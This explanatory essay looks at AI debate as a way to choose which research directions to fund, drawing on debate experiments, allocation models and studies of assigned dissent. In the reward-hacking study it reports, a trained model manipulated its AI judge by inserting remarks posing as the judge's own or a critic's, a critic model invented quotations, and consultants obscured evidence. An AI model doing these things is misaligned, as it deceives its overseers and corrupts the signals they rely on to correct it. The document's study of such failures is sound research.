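# Rules for AI debate that credit speculative upside and neglected research options

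## What an AI debate about research directions is, and which rules have been proposed

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems. Two systems, called debaters, argue over a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, decides which one argued better. Each debater is rewarded for persuading the judge. The method exists because people increasingly ask AI systems questions whose answers they cannot check. An argument between two strong systems might show a weaker judge where an answer goes wrong.

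An organisation could use the same procedure to decide what to work on. The judge would then decide which research direction (a line of work that could receive staff, computing power or money) deserves the next part of the budget. These debates may favour directions that are legible, meaning easy for an outsider to understand and check soon. They may undervalue long-horizon work, whose main results nobody can check within the normal review period. Such work often has speculative upside, meaning a large possible benefit with a low or poorly known probability. Several rules for running the debate are meant to correct the bias towards legible work.

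### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method. Their game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

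The judge also needs an instruction, such as to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The debaters improve by playing against copies of themselves. After training, nobody has to run the debate, because the opening answer should already be able to survive one.

All of this depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

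They illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. One debater, Alice, recommends Alaska, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The debaters follow one line of argument to its end instead of listing every consideration about beaches and temperatures. Because each had an incentive to choose its strongest reply, the judge can take that line as evidence about the many arguments that neither side made.

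The same approach can reduce an enormous calculation to one small check. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some huge number, and Bob thinks her count is wrong. Alice must also give the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on, until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. With perfect play, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) calculations could settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE this way, which means any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent to challenge the answers, the same judge could settle only problems in the class NP, which have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and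 do not expect real systems to reach so far.

Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying debater took turns choosing them, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. The rules required the liar to name its false digit in advance. Without that rule, the liar could change its answer during the game, and the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4%.

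Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge hears no opponent, though in many versions the judge can ask questions. A team pitching its own project to a funder is in a position similar to the consultant's. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023. In their sessions with people, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Some experiments assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which can make debate look better by comparison because the model must defend an answer it would never have given. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it arrived at itself.

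People seem to learn more from debate than from consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 participants on little-known scientific and technological developments, after giving about half of them a false belief about the topic. Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. An AI judging research directions therefore may not benefit from debate as much as a person would.

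### Two studies with an answer key

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weak AI judge tell right answers from wrong ones when a stronger model wrote them. The test used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles, all of which a program can mark. A proposer wrote a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge ruled on whether the solution was correct. Unlike in the 2018 game, the critic could side with the proposer, and both could win. The baseline was open consultancy.

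Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right answers and a score for recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had done its own checking.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
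|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (no clear effect) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (no clear effect) | 67% → 53% |

The gain on the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. The two judges that gained nothing tended to summarise the objection as testimony instead. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have approved. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. The judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict with and without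 them 94–99% of the time. Only five pairings were tested, and Elasky and colleagues present their account of when debate helps as a hypothesis.

Those verdicts were on finished answers from models that had not trained on the judge's decisions. Training is a harsher test, because a model that learns from a judge's approval also learns the judge's weak spots. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises while the quality of the work falls. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained one model to play two roles on competition-style mathematics problems. "Alice" wrote solutions, and "Bob" argued that they were wrong. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, voted eight times on each exchange. Alice's reward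 was the share of votes she won, *r*, and Bob's was 1 − *r*.

Without Bob, Alice soon learned to manipulate the judge instead of working on the mathematics. She inserted remarks that posed as the judge's own or as a critic's, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her answers contained them. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the true answers, a rough ceiling, reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap: (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63). The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy holding up as training went on, since someone without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

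In early trials with no word limit, Bob won nearly every exchange by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues also tried two prompts for Bob, one telling him to confirm correct solutions and the other to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, he picked at small ambiguities and rarely conceded under either prompt, because the reward overrode the instruction to confirm correct solutions. When the experimenters weakened the judge, Bob began to invent quotations, and the judge accepted them as real. Giving Alice a reply to Bob's critique then recovered much of the lost accuracy. Rebuttals added nothing in the other finding, but the judges differed, and a judge may need a rebuttal when it cannot check an objection itself.

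### Why a research direction is harder to judge

In both studies, the experimenters could count the judge's mistakes because they had a test program or a reference answer. Nobody has a reference answer for which research direction to fund. Kenton and colleagues call transfer to domains without reference answers the most critical open question about their method, and Elasky and colleagues, who name research ideation among their long-term aims, say their experiments do not test it.

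*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes what makes such tasks difficult. It discusses plans to have AI systems take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The paper places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as checking a mathematical proof, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria. Some are still easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. The paper's examples of these include "steering a body of research" and dividing resources between directions. This work involves asking whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole collection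 is broad enough.

Bowkis and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, doubt that debate in its present form can handle tasks of this kind. A debate is supposed to break a hard question into easier ones, but some of these will still call for judgement, and experts will disagree about them. Existing methods also have no good way to recombine pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses. They say that breaking the question up can still help if each piece is easier to judge than the whole. It is unknown whether this is true of research questions.

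The prime-counting debate worked because it ended at a number the judge could test. A debate about research directions may end at a disagreement over whether an approach has a 1% or a 5% chance of working, which no test available this year will settle. Irving and colleagues remark that there is no useful debate about how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. The results of long-horizon research likewise stay unknown for years. If a direction loses the debate, its results may never be known, because nobody does the work, and a judge who wrongly rejected it would not find out.

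Experts are only a partial substitute for an answer key. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two human experts scored the same 50 research proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The best AI judges agreed with the experts' average about as well as the experts agreed with each other. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), one AI judge came about as close to the human panel's scores as individual reviewers did, but ranked the proposals quite differently from the panel (a rank correlation of 0.28). Disagreement is probably worse where experiments offer little guidance. Carlsmith argues in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) that people can evaluate work with experimental feedback or formal proofs far better than conceptual work, and notes that researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

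A hypothetical example shows how this could favour the legible direction. Suppose a laboratory can fund one of two projects. Project A extends an existing test for false statements by AI models. It has a 90% chance of success and would be worth 10 units of whatever the laboratory values. Project B seeks a theory of when good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. It has a 3% chance of success and would be worth 500 units. B is the better bet because it yields 15 units on average, compared with 9 for A. In the debate, A's side can point to last year's results and promise new ones in four months, while B's side, if honest, has to concede that its project will almost certainly fail. A's debater need only ask B's for one result that the judge could check within the year. The judge can reasonably side with A, because if B's real chance of success were 1%, it would yield only 5 units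 on average and A would be the right choice. Nothing said in the debate can show which figure is correct.

Wei Dai makes a related argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Safety problems that company leaders and policymakers find hard to understand are likely to be hard for researchers and funders too, so they tend to be neglected. Dai gives reasoning for this but no data.

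There is some evidence that AI judges lean the opposite way. *HindSight* (2026) compared AI judges' scores for machine-generated research ideas with the research that scientists later published. The judges favoured ambitious, broadly stated ideas, which rarely matched later papers, and the ideas they rated as more novel tended to do worse. This measure is also biased, since an idea that opened an entirely new field would match nothing and score badly. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that AI judges of machine-learning ideas tended to rate novelty as medium. Neither study tested judges in a debate. Still, rule-writers should find out which way a particular judge leans before correcting for it, because extra help for speculative work would increase the bias of a judge that already overrates it.

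### The four proposed rules

Four rules are meant to protect long-horizon work in such debates:

- Whoever runs the debate assigns a designated advocate, a debater whose job is to argue for a direction that would otherwise get weaker advocacy than its merits warrant.
- The funder sets aside a reserved quota, a share of the budget that only long-horizon work may receive.
- The judge weighs the quality of the reasoning for each direction and gives no credit for the sheer volume of evidence on one side.
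- The debaters must state, and the judge must count, each direction's option value, which is what the organisation gains by being able to decide later, after learning more.

An advocate changes what the judge hears, the rules on reasoning and option value change how the judge scores it, and a quota takes part of the decision away from the judge. In the made-up case, an advocate would make sure that B got a competent defence, but the dispute over 1% or 3% would remain. Option-value accounting would raise the possibility of a pilot, a small first stage that might narrow the dispute before anyone paid for the full programme.

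No published experiment appears to have tested any of the four proposed rules on debates about research strategy. Most of the evidence for and against them comes from related settings, such as debates on questions with known answers and AI systems that score research proposals. The most similar working system is probably Google's Co-Scientist, which uses AI agents to generate and rank scientific hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a tournament that pairs the leading hypotheses against each other. A simulated scientific debate of several turns decides each match, and the results feed into an Elo rating like those used in chess. The tournament is meant to direct scientists' time and computing resources to the most promising hypotheses. However, it ranks ideas that serve a given research goal, while a debate about research directions has to choose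 between goals.

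## Framing the question and listing the options

Before a debate starts, somebody has to word the question and decide which research directions may compete, and either choice can settle the result. A judge asked whether a theory is true will look for supporting evidence, and speculative work has little. Asking whether the theory deserves the next few months of staff time instead requires the judge to consider what the work could lead to and how many people are already doing it.

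### Believing a theory and working on it

In 1977, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished the context of acceptance, in which scientists ask whether the evidence entitles them to treat a theory as true, from the context of pursuit, in which they ask whether it deserves further work. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, explain why an argument can be too weak for acceptance and still good enough for pursuit. A new theory's resemblance to a successful one doesn't show that it is true, but may be a sensible reason to spend a month on it. Often there is no evidence yet, because the work would have to produce it. A laboratory can also reasonably work on two incompatible theories, even though they can't both be true.

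Laudan also proposed a measure for each context, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*. He thought scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems, and pursue the one that is solving problems fastest. In a funding debate, his measure of pursuit would probably favour legible work, which tends to produce small results at a steady rate. It also depends on how people count problems. The encyclopedia's example is the motion of the planets, which could be one problem or eight, and a debater who only wants to win would choose whichever count helped. Duerr and Fischer prefer to compare each project's expected contribution to knowledge with its cost. This is closer to what a funder needs, although they expect the comparison to depend more on expert judgement than on calculation.

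Choosing which research directions to pursue usually means dividing a budget among them. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that X-ray photographs give a chemist a better chance of finding it than guessing with toy models. Each chemist therefore reasonably uses X-rays, and the community never finds the structure, because only model-building would have worked. A debate that picks one winner can fail in the same way. If the judge compares two directions once for each month of staff time and prefers the same one every time, the other gets nothing, even if everyone involved would have wanted to spend a little on it.

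Kitcher worked out when a community should divide its people. Suppose a method with *n* people succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*rn*)). Here *p* is the chance it would have with unlimited staff, and *r* measures how quickly it responds to extra people. If *N* people are available for two methods, and both methods can't succeed, the chance of success is highest when the number working on the better one is

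*n* = (*rN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*r*.

Dividing the workforce is best whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is smaller than *rN*. This happens when there are many people, the methods respond quickly, or their prospects are similar. With 100 people, *p*₁ = 60%, *p*₂ = 10% and *r* = 0.05, about 68 people should use the better method and 32 the worse one. The community then has a 66% chance of success, compared with 60% if everybody uses the better method.

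Such numbers shouldn't be read as a recommended split, because Muldoon and Weisberg found in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* that weakening the idealised assumptions in models of this kind can reverse their predictions. A different model gives some support to the general case for variety. In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), mavericks who explored on their own made the scientists who followed others more productive, and in many research domains a mixture of the two was best. Moving people between options is also difficult, since an engineer who builds tests can't become a theorist just because a judge reassigns a month of work. *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) examines the practical difficulties of transferring scientists from one method to another.

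### What the next researcher-month is worth

Kitcher's chemists all wanted the same answer, but a laboratory's research directions usually have different goals. To compare them, the laboratory needs a common unit of value. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researcher-months to assign. Direction A, legible evaluations of AI models, already has 60 of them. Direction B, speculative theory about how those models will behave in new situations, has 2. The remaining 38 are unassigned.

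Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the staff time in a direction adds the same amount of value. If direction *i* has *x*ᵢ months, its total value is *k*ᵢ ln *x*ᵢ plus a constant, and the next month is worth

*k*ᵢ / *x*ᵢ.

The number *k*ᵢ combines how important the direction is with how well it responds to effort. Let *k* be 90 for A and 10 for B. The next month is then worth 90/60 = 1.5 in A and 10/2 = 5 in B. B wins the month although A's *k* is nine times as large, because so few people are working on B. This is the argument from neglectedness. (Strictly, these are rates at the present staffing. A whole extra month would add about 4.1 in B, because going from two months to three is a large step.)

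The remaining 38 months should be split between A and B, because B's advantage shrinks as B receives more months and disappears once it holds about 6.7. The best division of the whole 100 is in proportion to *k*, with 90 for A and 10 for B, so A should receive 30 of the unassigned months and B should receive 8. That adds about 53 units of value, compared with 44 if A received all 38 and 30 if B did. A judge who correctly found that B deserved the next month, but then gave B all 38, would therefore do worse than a judge who ignored B. The debaters should instead be asked how to divide the 38 months.

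Cotton-Barratt gave some support for the logarithmic curve in posts published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, arguing that the expected benefits of working on a problem of unknown difficulty should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources. For example, if a problem might take anywhere from 10 to 1,000 months and nobody has any idea how long, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of reaching the solution. Cotton-Barratt then considered a field containing many separate problems.

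Other curves give neglected work a smaller bonus. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* discusses a family of curves in which the next month is worth *k* / *x*^η. Setting η to 1 gives the logarithmic case. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy used 0.375 in 2021 to model the returns to money spent through GiveWell, which recommends charities. A has 30 times as many months as B, so B's small size multiplies its value relative to A's by 30 on the logarithmic curve, but by only 3.6 when η is 0.375. If A's *k* is still nine times B's, B is the better use of the next month on the logarithmic curve and A is better on the other. Research laboratories are very different from GiveWell's charities, so 0.375 may not apply to them, but a debater who relies on neglectedness should have to defend the curve as well as the count of staff.

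### When neglect is a warning

A research direction may have few people working on it because others examined it and left. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* raises the objection that other funders may know something about a charitable cause's importance or tractability that you don't. In the laboratory, such knowledge would lower *k* for B. At *k* = 2, the next month in B is worth 2/2 = 1, so A is the better choice.

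| *k* for B | Next month in A | Next month in B | Best use of the 38 unassigned months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 5 | 30 to A, 8 to B |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | about 37 to A, 1 to B |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | almost all to A |

So the formula alone cannot establish that B deserves more. It gives the debaters a threshold of 3, and they can argue about whether *k* for B is above or below it. That may be at least as hard to settle as whether a project has a 1% or a 3% chance of success.

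They can at least argue about why B has so few people. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* recommends looking for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to their impact, such as a difference in values. The laboratory could look for similar reasons: perhaps theory produces too few publications for researchers who need a new job in two years, or the idea is too recent for many people to have looked at it. Both debaters have an incentive to invent a convenient history. The debater for A will suggest that experts tried B and gave up, and the debater for B will suggest that nobody ever tried. Anyone who claims that B was tried should have to name the attempt, the people involved and their reasons for stopping, and anyone who claims that it wasn't should have to show where they searched and found nothing.

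Debaters can also manipulate the staff count. Suppose researchers elsewhere already spend 28 months a year on the same theory. If the count includes them, *x* for B is 30 and the next month of work on B is worth 0.33 instead of 5. B's debater will want to count only this laboratory's staff, while A's debater will want to count researchers everywhere for B but only this laboratory's staff for A. The organisers should set the same boundary for every direction before they assign sides.

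Assuming logarithmic returns has another weakness, which matters more for long programmes. It always treats the first months as the most valuable, but many long programmes achieve little until they have enough people, tools or shared results, then progress quickly, and slow down again near the end. Feng argues that alternative proteins such as cultivated meat haven't reached the stage where progress speeds up, even though more than $2 billion in public funding makes them look less neglected than campaigns for cage-free farming. A funder who moved money away from them because they no longer seemed neglected could delay that stage.

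Kitcher also considered a curve of this shape. Suppose B follows it and needs 30 months to reach its full potential. Two months of work would achieve about 1% of that potential, and 15 months would achieve half. The sixteenth month would be worth more than three times as much as the third, whereas on the logarithmic curve it would be worth about a sixth as much. If the debate covers one month at a time, B will get no time, since no single month looks worthwhile. Kitcher's scientists can get stuck in the same way, because one person who switches methods adds too little to make the new method worthwhile. He suggests that the head of a laboratory could move a whole group at once. In a debate, B's side should be able to bid for a block, say the 28 months B still needs, and A's side should have to explain what it would do with the same 28. This is a large bet unless the laboratory can fund B in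 stages. It also lets debaters claim that any disappointing project is just short of the size it needs. The side asking for a block should therefore state the required size before the debate and keep to it afterwards.

### How directions enter and leave the list

All of this assumes that B is on the list. Google's Co-Scientist has detailed rules about which ideas compete in its tournament and how. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, a first review, done without searching the web, discards hypotheses that seem flawed, already known or otherwise unsuitable. By default, hypotheses must also be testable within limits set by the scientist. If that requirement were applied to research directions, it could remove B before any debate, although users can add their own criteria.

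Each hypothesis enters the tournament with a rating of 1200. The system tends to match similar hypotheses, and gives newer and top-ranking ones priority for matches. Top-ranked hypotheses get multi-turn debates, while lower-ranked ones get a single-turn comparison. This saves computing power, but the system's developers found that a debate prompt ranked high-quality hypotheses more accurately than a simple comparison and reduced the influence of the order in which the two ideas appeared. Lower-ranked ideas therefore get the less reliable procedure, and an idea that the system underrates at the start has less chance to recover. Meanwhile, another part of the system keeps producing variations on the leading hypotheses, sometimes by simplifying them so that they are easier to test.

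A laboratory with only a few directions can hold a full debate on every pair, since five directions make only ten pairs. With a longer list, the organisers could give every direction one full debate before any ranking takes effect, and later choose some of the lower-ranked ones at random for another.

An AI system that screens the list may also favour some topics before it has processed any argument. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two language models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life sciences journals. Each model scored each article five times for rigour, originality and significance. The word "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the articles in the upper half of GPT-OSS-120B's scores and 3.2% of those in the lower half. The figures for "questionnaire" were 1.8% and 5.3%. In general, molecular and theoretical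 studies, including work on genes and cells, scored higher than studies of people, including patients and students. Many of these differences also appeared within single journals, so differences between journals can't explain all of them.

Thelwall had no expert scores for the same articles, so nobody can say how much of this is bias. The virus papers may have been better. But the two models disagreed systematically, with Gemma 3 27B giving relatively higher scores to machine-learning research, so at least one of them must be biased. The preference for theoretical work is another reason to doubt that AI judges always favour the legible option, though a theoretical biology paper with results is still far more legible than an undeveloped theory. Thelwall also warns that using one model for every decision could bias the overall outcome more than using a range of experts with different biases.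 Screening directions with two models would help only in part, because these two shared many preferences. A person should check every direction that the models would remove.

Writing style may also affect the score. The word most strongly associated with a high score was "we", while headings such as "objectives" and "methods" were associated with low scores. Thelwall didn't test whether changing the wording changes the score, but describing every direction in the same format takes little effort.

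Other directions never reach a list because few people can see the problem they address. Wei Dai calls such problems illegible and argues that company leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a safety problem they understand remains unsolved. Solving the legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones, which leaders won't wait to solve. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have low or even negative value for preventing catastrophe. On this view, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

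If Dai is right, *k* for the laboratory's evaluations could be below zero, and then neglect elsewhere wouldn't affect the comparison. One reply, which Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal, is that researchers may need to solve a legible problem first to gain the knowledge and skills for a less legible one. Dai would then ask whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Another critic distrusts any argument that a good thing is bad because other people will respond to it badly. Dai answered that people make the same kind of argument against work that makes AI more capable, but the critic thought that case was different because such work directly builds something dangerous. A third reply is that some safety researchers already choose problems that AI companies don't yet see but will probably recognise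 in time to use a solution. The dispute depends on how leaders decide when to release a system, and neither side offers data on that.

The argument is still useful for drawing up the list, because it suggests an option that a contest between A and B leaves out. The laboratory could spend a few months stating B's problem clearly enough for outsiders to judge it, without yet trying to solve it.

### Incentives in drawing up the list

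A debater who can add options can gain from duplicates. If the laboratory divides its 38 months equally among the listed directions, and only A and B are listed, each gets 19. If A's side enters three versions of A, they get 28.5 months between them and B gets 9.5. Under a rule that picks one winner, duplicates can instead hurt an option by splitting its votes. If six of ten judges prefer theory but split evenly between two versions of it, evaluations win with four votes against three for each version.

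Merging duplicates removes both incentives. Co-Scientist has a component that measures how similar hypotheses are, groups related ones and removes duplicates. But a debater can misuse merging. A's side might argue that B is a branch of evaluations, so that B gets merged into a direction that already has 60 months. A sensible test for duplicates is whether success in one direction would make work on the other pointless. Someone with no stake in either direction should apply the test after hearing from the people who proposed them.

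Splitting a direction can also distort the neglectedness formula. If B's side divides its theory into two topics with one month each and claims *k* = 10 for both, each appears to be worth 10 for the next month. The two topics should share the original *k*, so that each is worth 5/1 = 5, the same value as before. A topic with no staff would have an infinite value, so the formula needs a minimum *x* to prevent a debater from winning by inventing a new direction.

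Debaters may also present a rival option in a weak form. A's side could describe B as a search for a complete theory of machine behaviour, which sounds hopeless, and then argue against that. In a tournament with ratings like Co-Scientist's, a weak newcomer also gives its opponents easy points, because it starts at 1200 and beating it counts as beating an average entry. The people who want to work on an option should write its description and be free to revise it. If B has no supporters present, an assigned advocate could do this. When the organisers merge duplicates, they should keep the strongest version. A newcomer's first few matches should also leave its opponents' ratings unchanged.

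Whoever controls the agenda may not need any of these tactics. B can't win if the question is "Which direction will give us a result by next summer?" The order of the matches can matter just as much. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to a third direction C, and C to A, which can happen if each comparison brings up a different consideration. In a knockout, the direction that sits out the first match will win. The organisers can avoid this by having every pair debated, and they should have neutral people agree on the wording of the question.

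Under open nomination, anybody affected by the budget may add a direction, so the debaters don't control the list. Co-Scientist allows a version of this, since scientists can enter their own hypotheses alongside the system's. The drawback is volume, as forty directions would make 780 pairs. Duerr and Fischer quote the philosopher Charles Peirce, who complained of an overwhelming flood of hypotheses, each of which takes time, energy and money to test. It helps to limit nominations per person and to check for old ideas under new names, provided that the checker can search the literature. When Co-Scientist's reviewing component rated published ideas for novelty, it gave them 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. The organisers should also publish each rejected direction with the reason, so that its nominator can respond. For example, "not testable this year" may be true of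 B, but it is a poor reason to leave B off the list.

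## Giving neglected directions an assigned advocate

A direction can be listed and described fairly and still lose because nobody argues for it well. In the laboratory example, 60 researcher-months of work on evaluations have given direction A experienced supporters, past results and ready answers to objections. Direction B, the speculative theory, has had only two months of work and has few of these advantages. The organisers could assign B an advocate even if nobody volunteers to defend it.

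The organisers must then choose which directions get an advocate, which model fills the role, how much it may say, what the judge knows about the arrangement and how to reward the advocate. They should first decide what the advocate's job is, because research on assigned dissent covers two different ones.

### Attacking the favourite or defending a rival

A devil's advocate argues against the plan that a group favours. The Catholic Church introduced the role in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The Church had only to accept or reject each candidate, so attacking the case for sainthood was enough. In dialectical inquiry, the critic must also propose and defend a different plan. Cosier, who compared the two methods as aids to strategic decisions, considers this the fundamental difference between them.

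A neglected direction needs dialectical inquiry. Suppose a devil's advocate persuades the judge that the next month of work on A is worth 1 unit instead of 1.5. The judge still doesn't know whether a month on B, the neglected direction, is worth 5 units or 0.3, and may well give the month to some third direction. B's advocate has to defend a definite plan that says who would do the work, what they would try first and how many months they need. It should attack A only where that changes the comparison with B.

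The experiments give somewhat more support to devil's advocacy. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Schwenk reviewed them in 1990 and found that people made better judgements when exposed to a devil's advocate than when not. Cosier says that field studies support dialectical inquiry but don't settle the matter, and that other findings suggest devil's advocacy may be superior. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. The groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

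Some of the improvement credited to assigned dissent may come from the added structure that both techniques give the discussion, as Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. These studies also measured how good the judgements and plans were, but not whether an unpopular alternative got a fair hearing, which is the reason for giving B an advocate.

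### Which directions qualify

Assigning an advocate to a neglected direction costs far less than funding a research programme, so the standard for getting one should be lower. If experts abandoned the direction for good reasons, the laboratory has wasted only one debate. Having few researchers could therefore be enough to qualify a direction for an advocate, even though it is weak evidence that the direction deserves funding.

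But a direction's debater may be better or worse than its staffing suggests. The organisers can check by having a stronger model defend the direction. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had pairs of models argue both sides of the same questions. OpenAI's GPT-o3 beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 80% of the time, even though both models defended every position. If B does much better with a stronger model defending it, B was underdefended. If it does no better, either its case is weak or the judge has already decided, and another advocate is unlikely to help.

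A's supporters could exploit the rule by presenting a branch of evaluations as a separate, neglected direction to gain a second speaker. Organisers who prefer A could give the only advocate to a hopeless direction, so that A wins easily and the procedure still looks fair. To prevent both, the organisers can merge duplicate directions first and publish the staffing threshold before anyone knows which directions fall below it. If too many qualify, the organisers can draw lots.

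### Who should fill the role

Groups of people decide better when someone sincerely disagrees, particularly if that person supports the best option. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked three-person groups of students to choose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But the experimenters divided the information so that each student initially saw three good and three bad points for C, and four good and two bad for each of the others. The group could discover that C was best only by combining what its members knew.

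| Views before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Groups with disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for the other groups. This is encouraging for assigning an advocate, because even a dissenter with the wrong answer helped. But the dissenters in this experiment believed what they said. The experimenters also couldn't assign people to prefer C, so the groups with a supporter of C weren't formed entirely at random.

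*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared sincere and assigned dissent among 201 employees and managers in three-person groups. In some groups, everyone favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The experimenters measured how much each group sought information that supported its existing preference. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

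A sincere supporter may be hard to find by chance. In a trial of the pilot exercise, only 9 of 83 students preferred C when given the partial information. At that rate, a random group of three has about a 29% chance of including a supporter of C, and a group of ten about 68%. Asking more people helps because they form their opinions somewhat independently, but AI models trained on similar data may all have the same doubts.

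Carro and colleagues tested whether a model's own opinion affects how well it argues. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked four models each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. The models debated these with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

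All four debaters were more persuasive when defending what they already believed. When the debaters spoke in turn, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-o3 were about equally persuasive when defending their own beliefs, but Claude Sonnet 4 did so much worse when arguing against its beliefs that GPT-o3 ranked well ahead overall. However, a different model, comparing single arguments, rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. A well-written case for B therefore doesn't show that B had a persuasive advocate.

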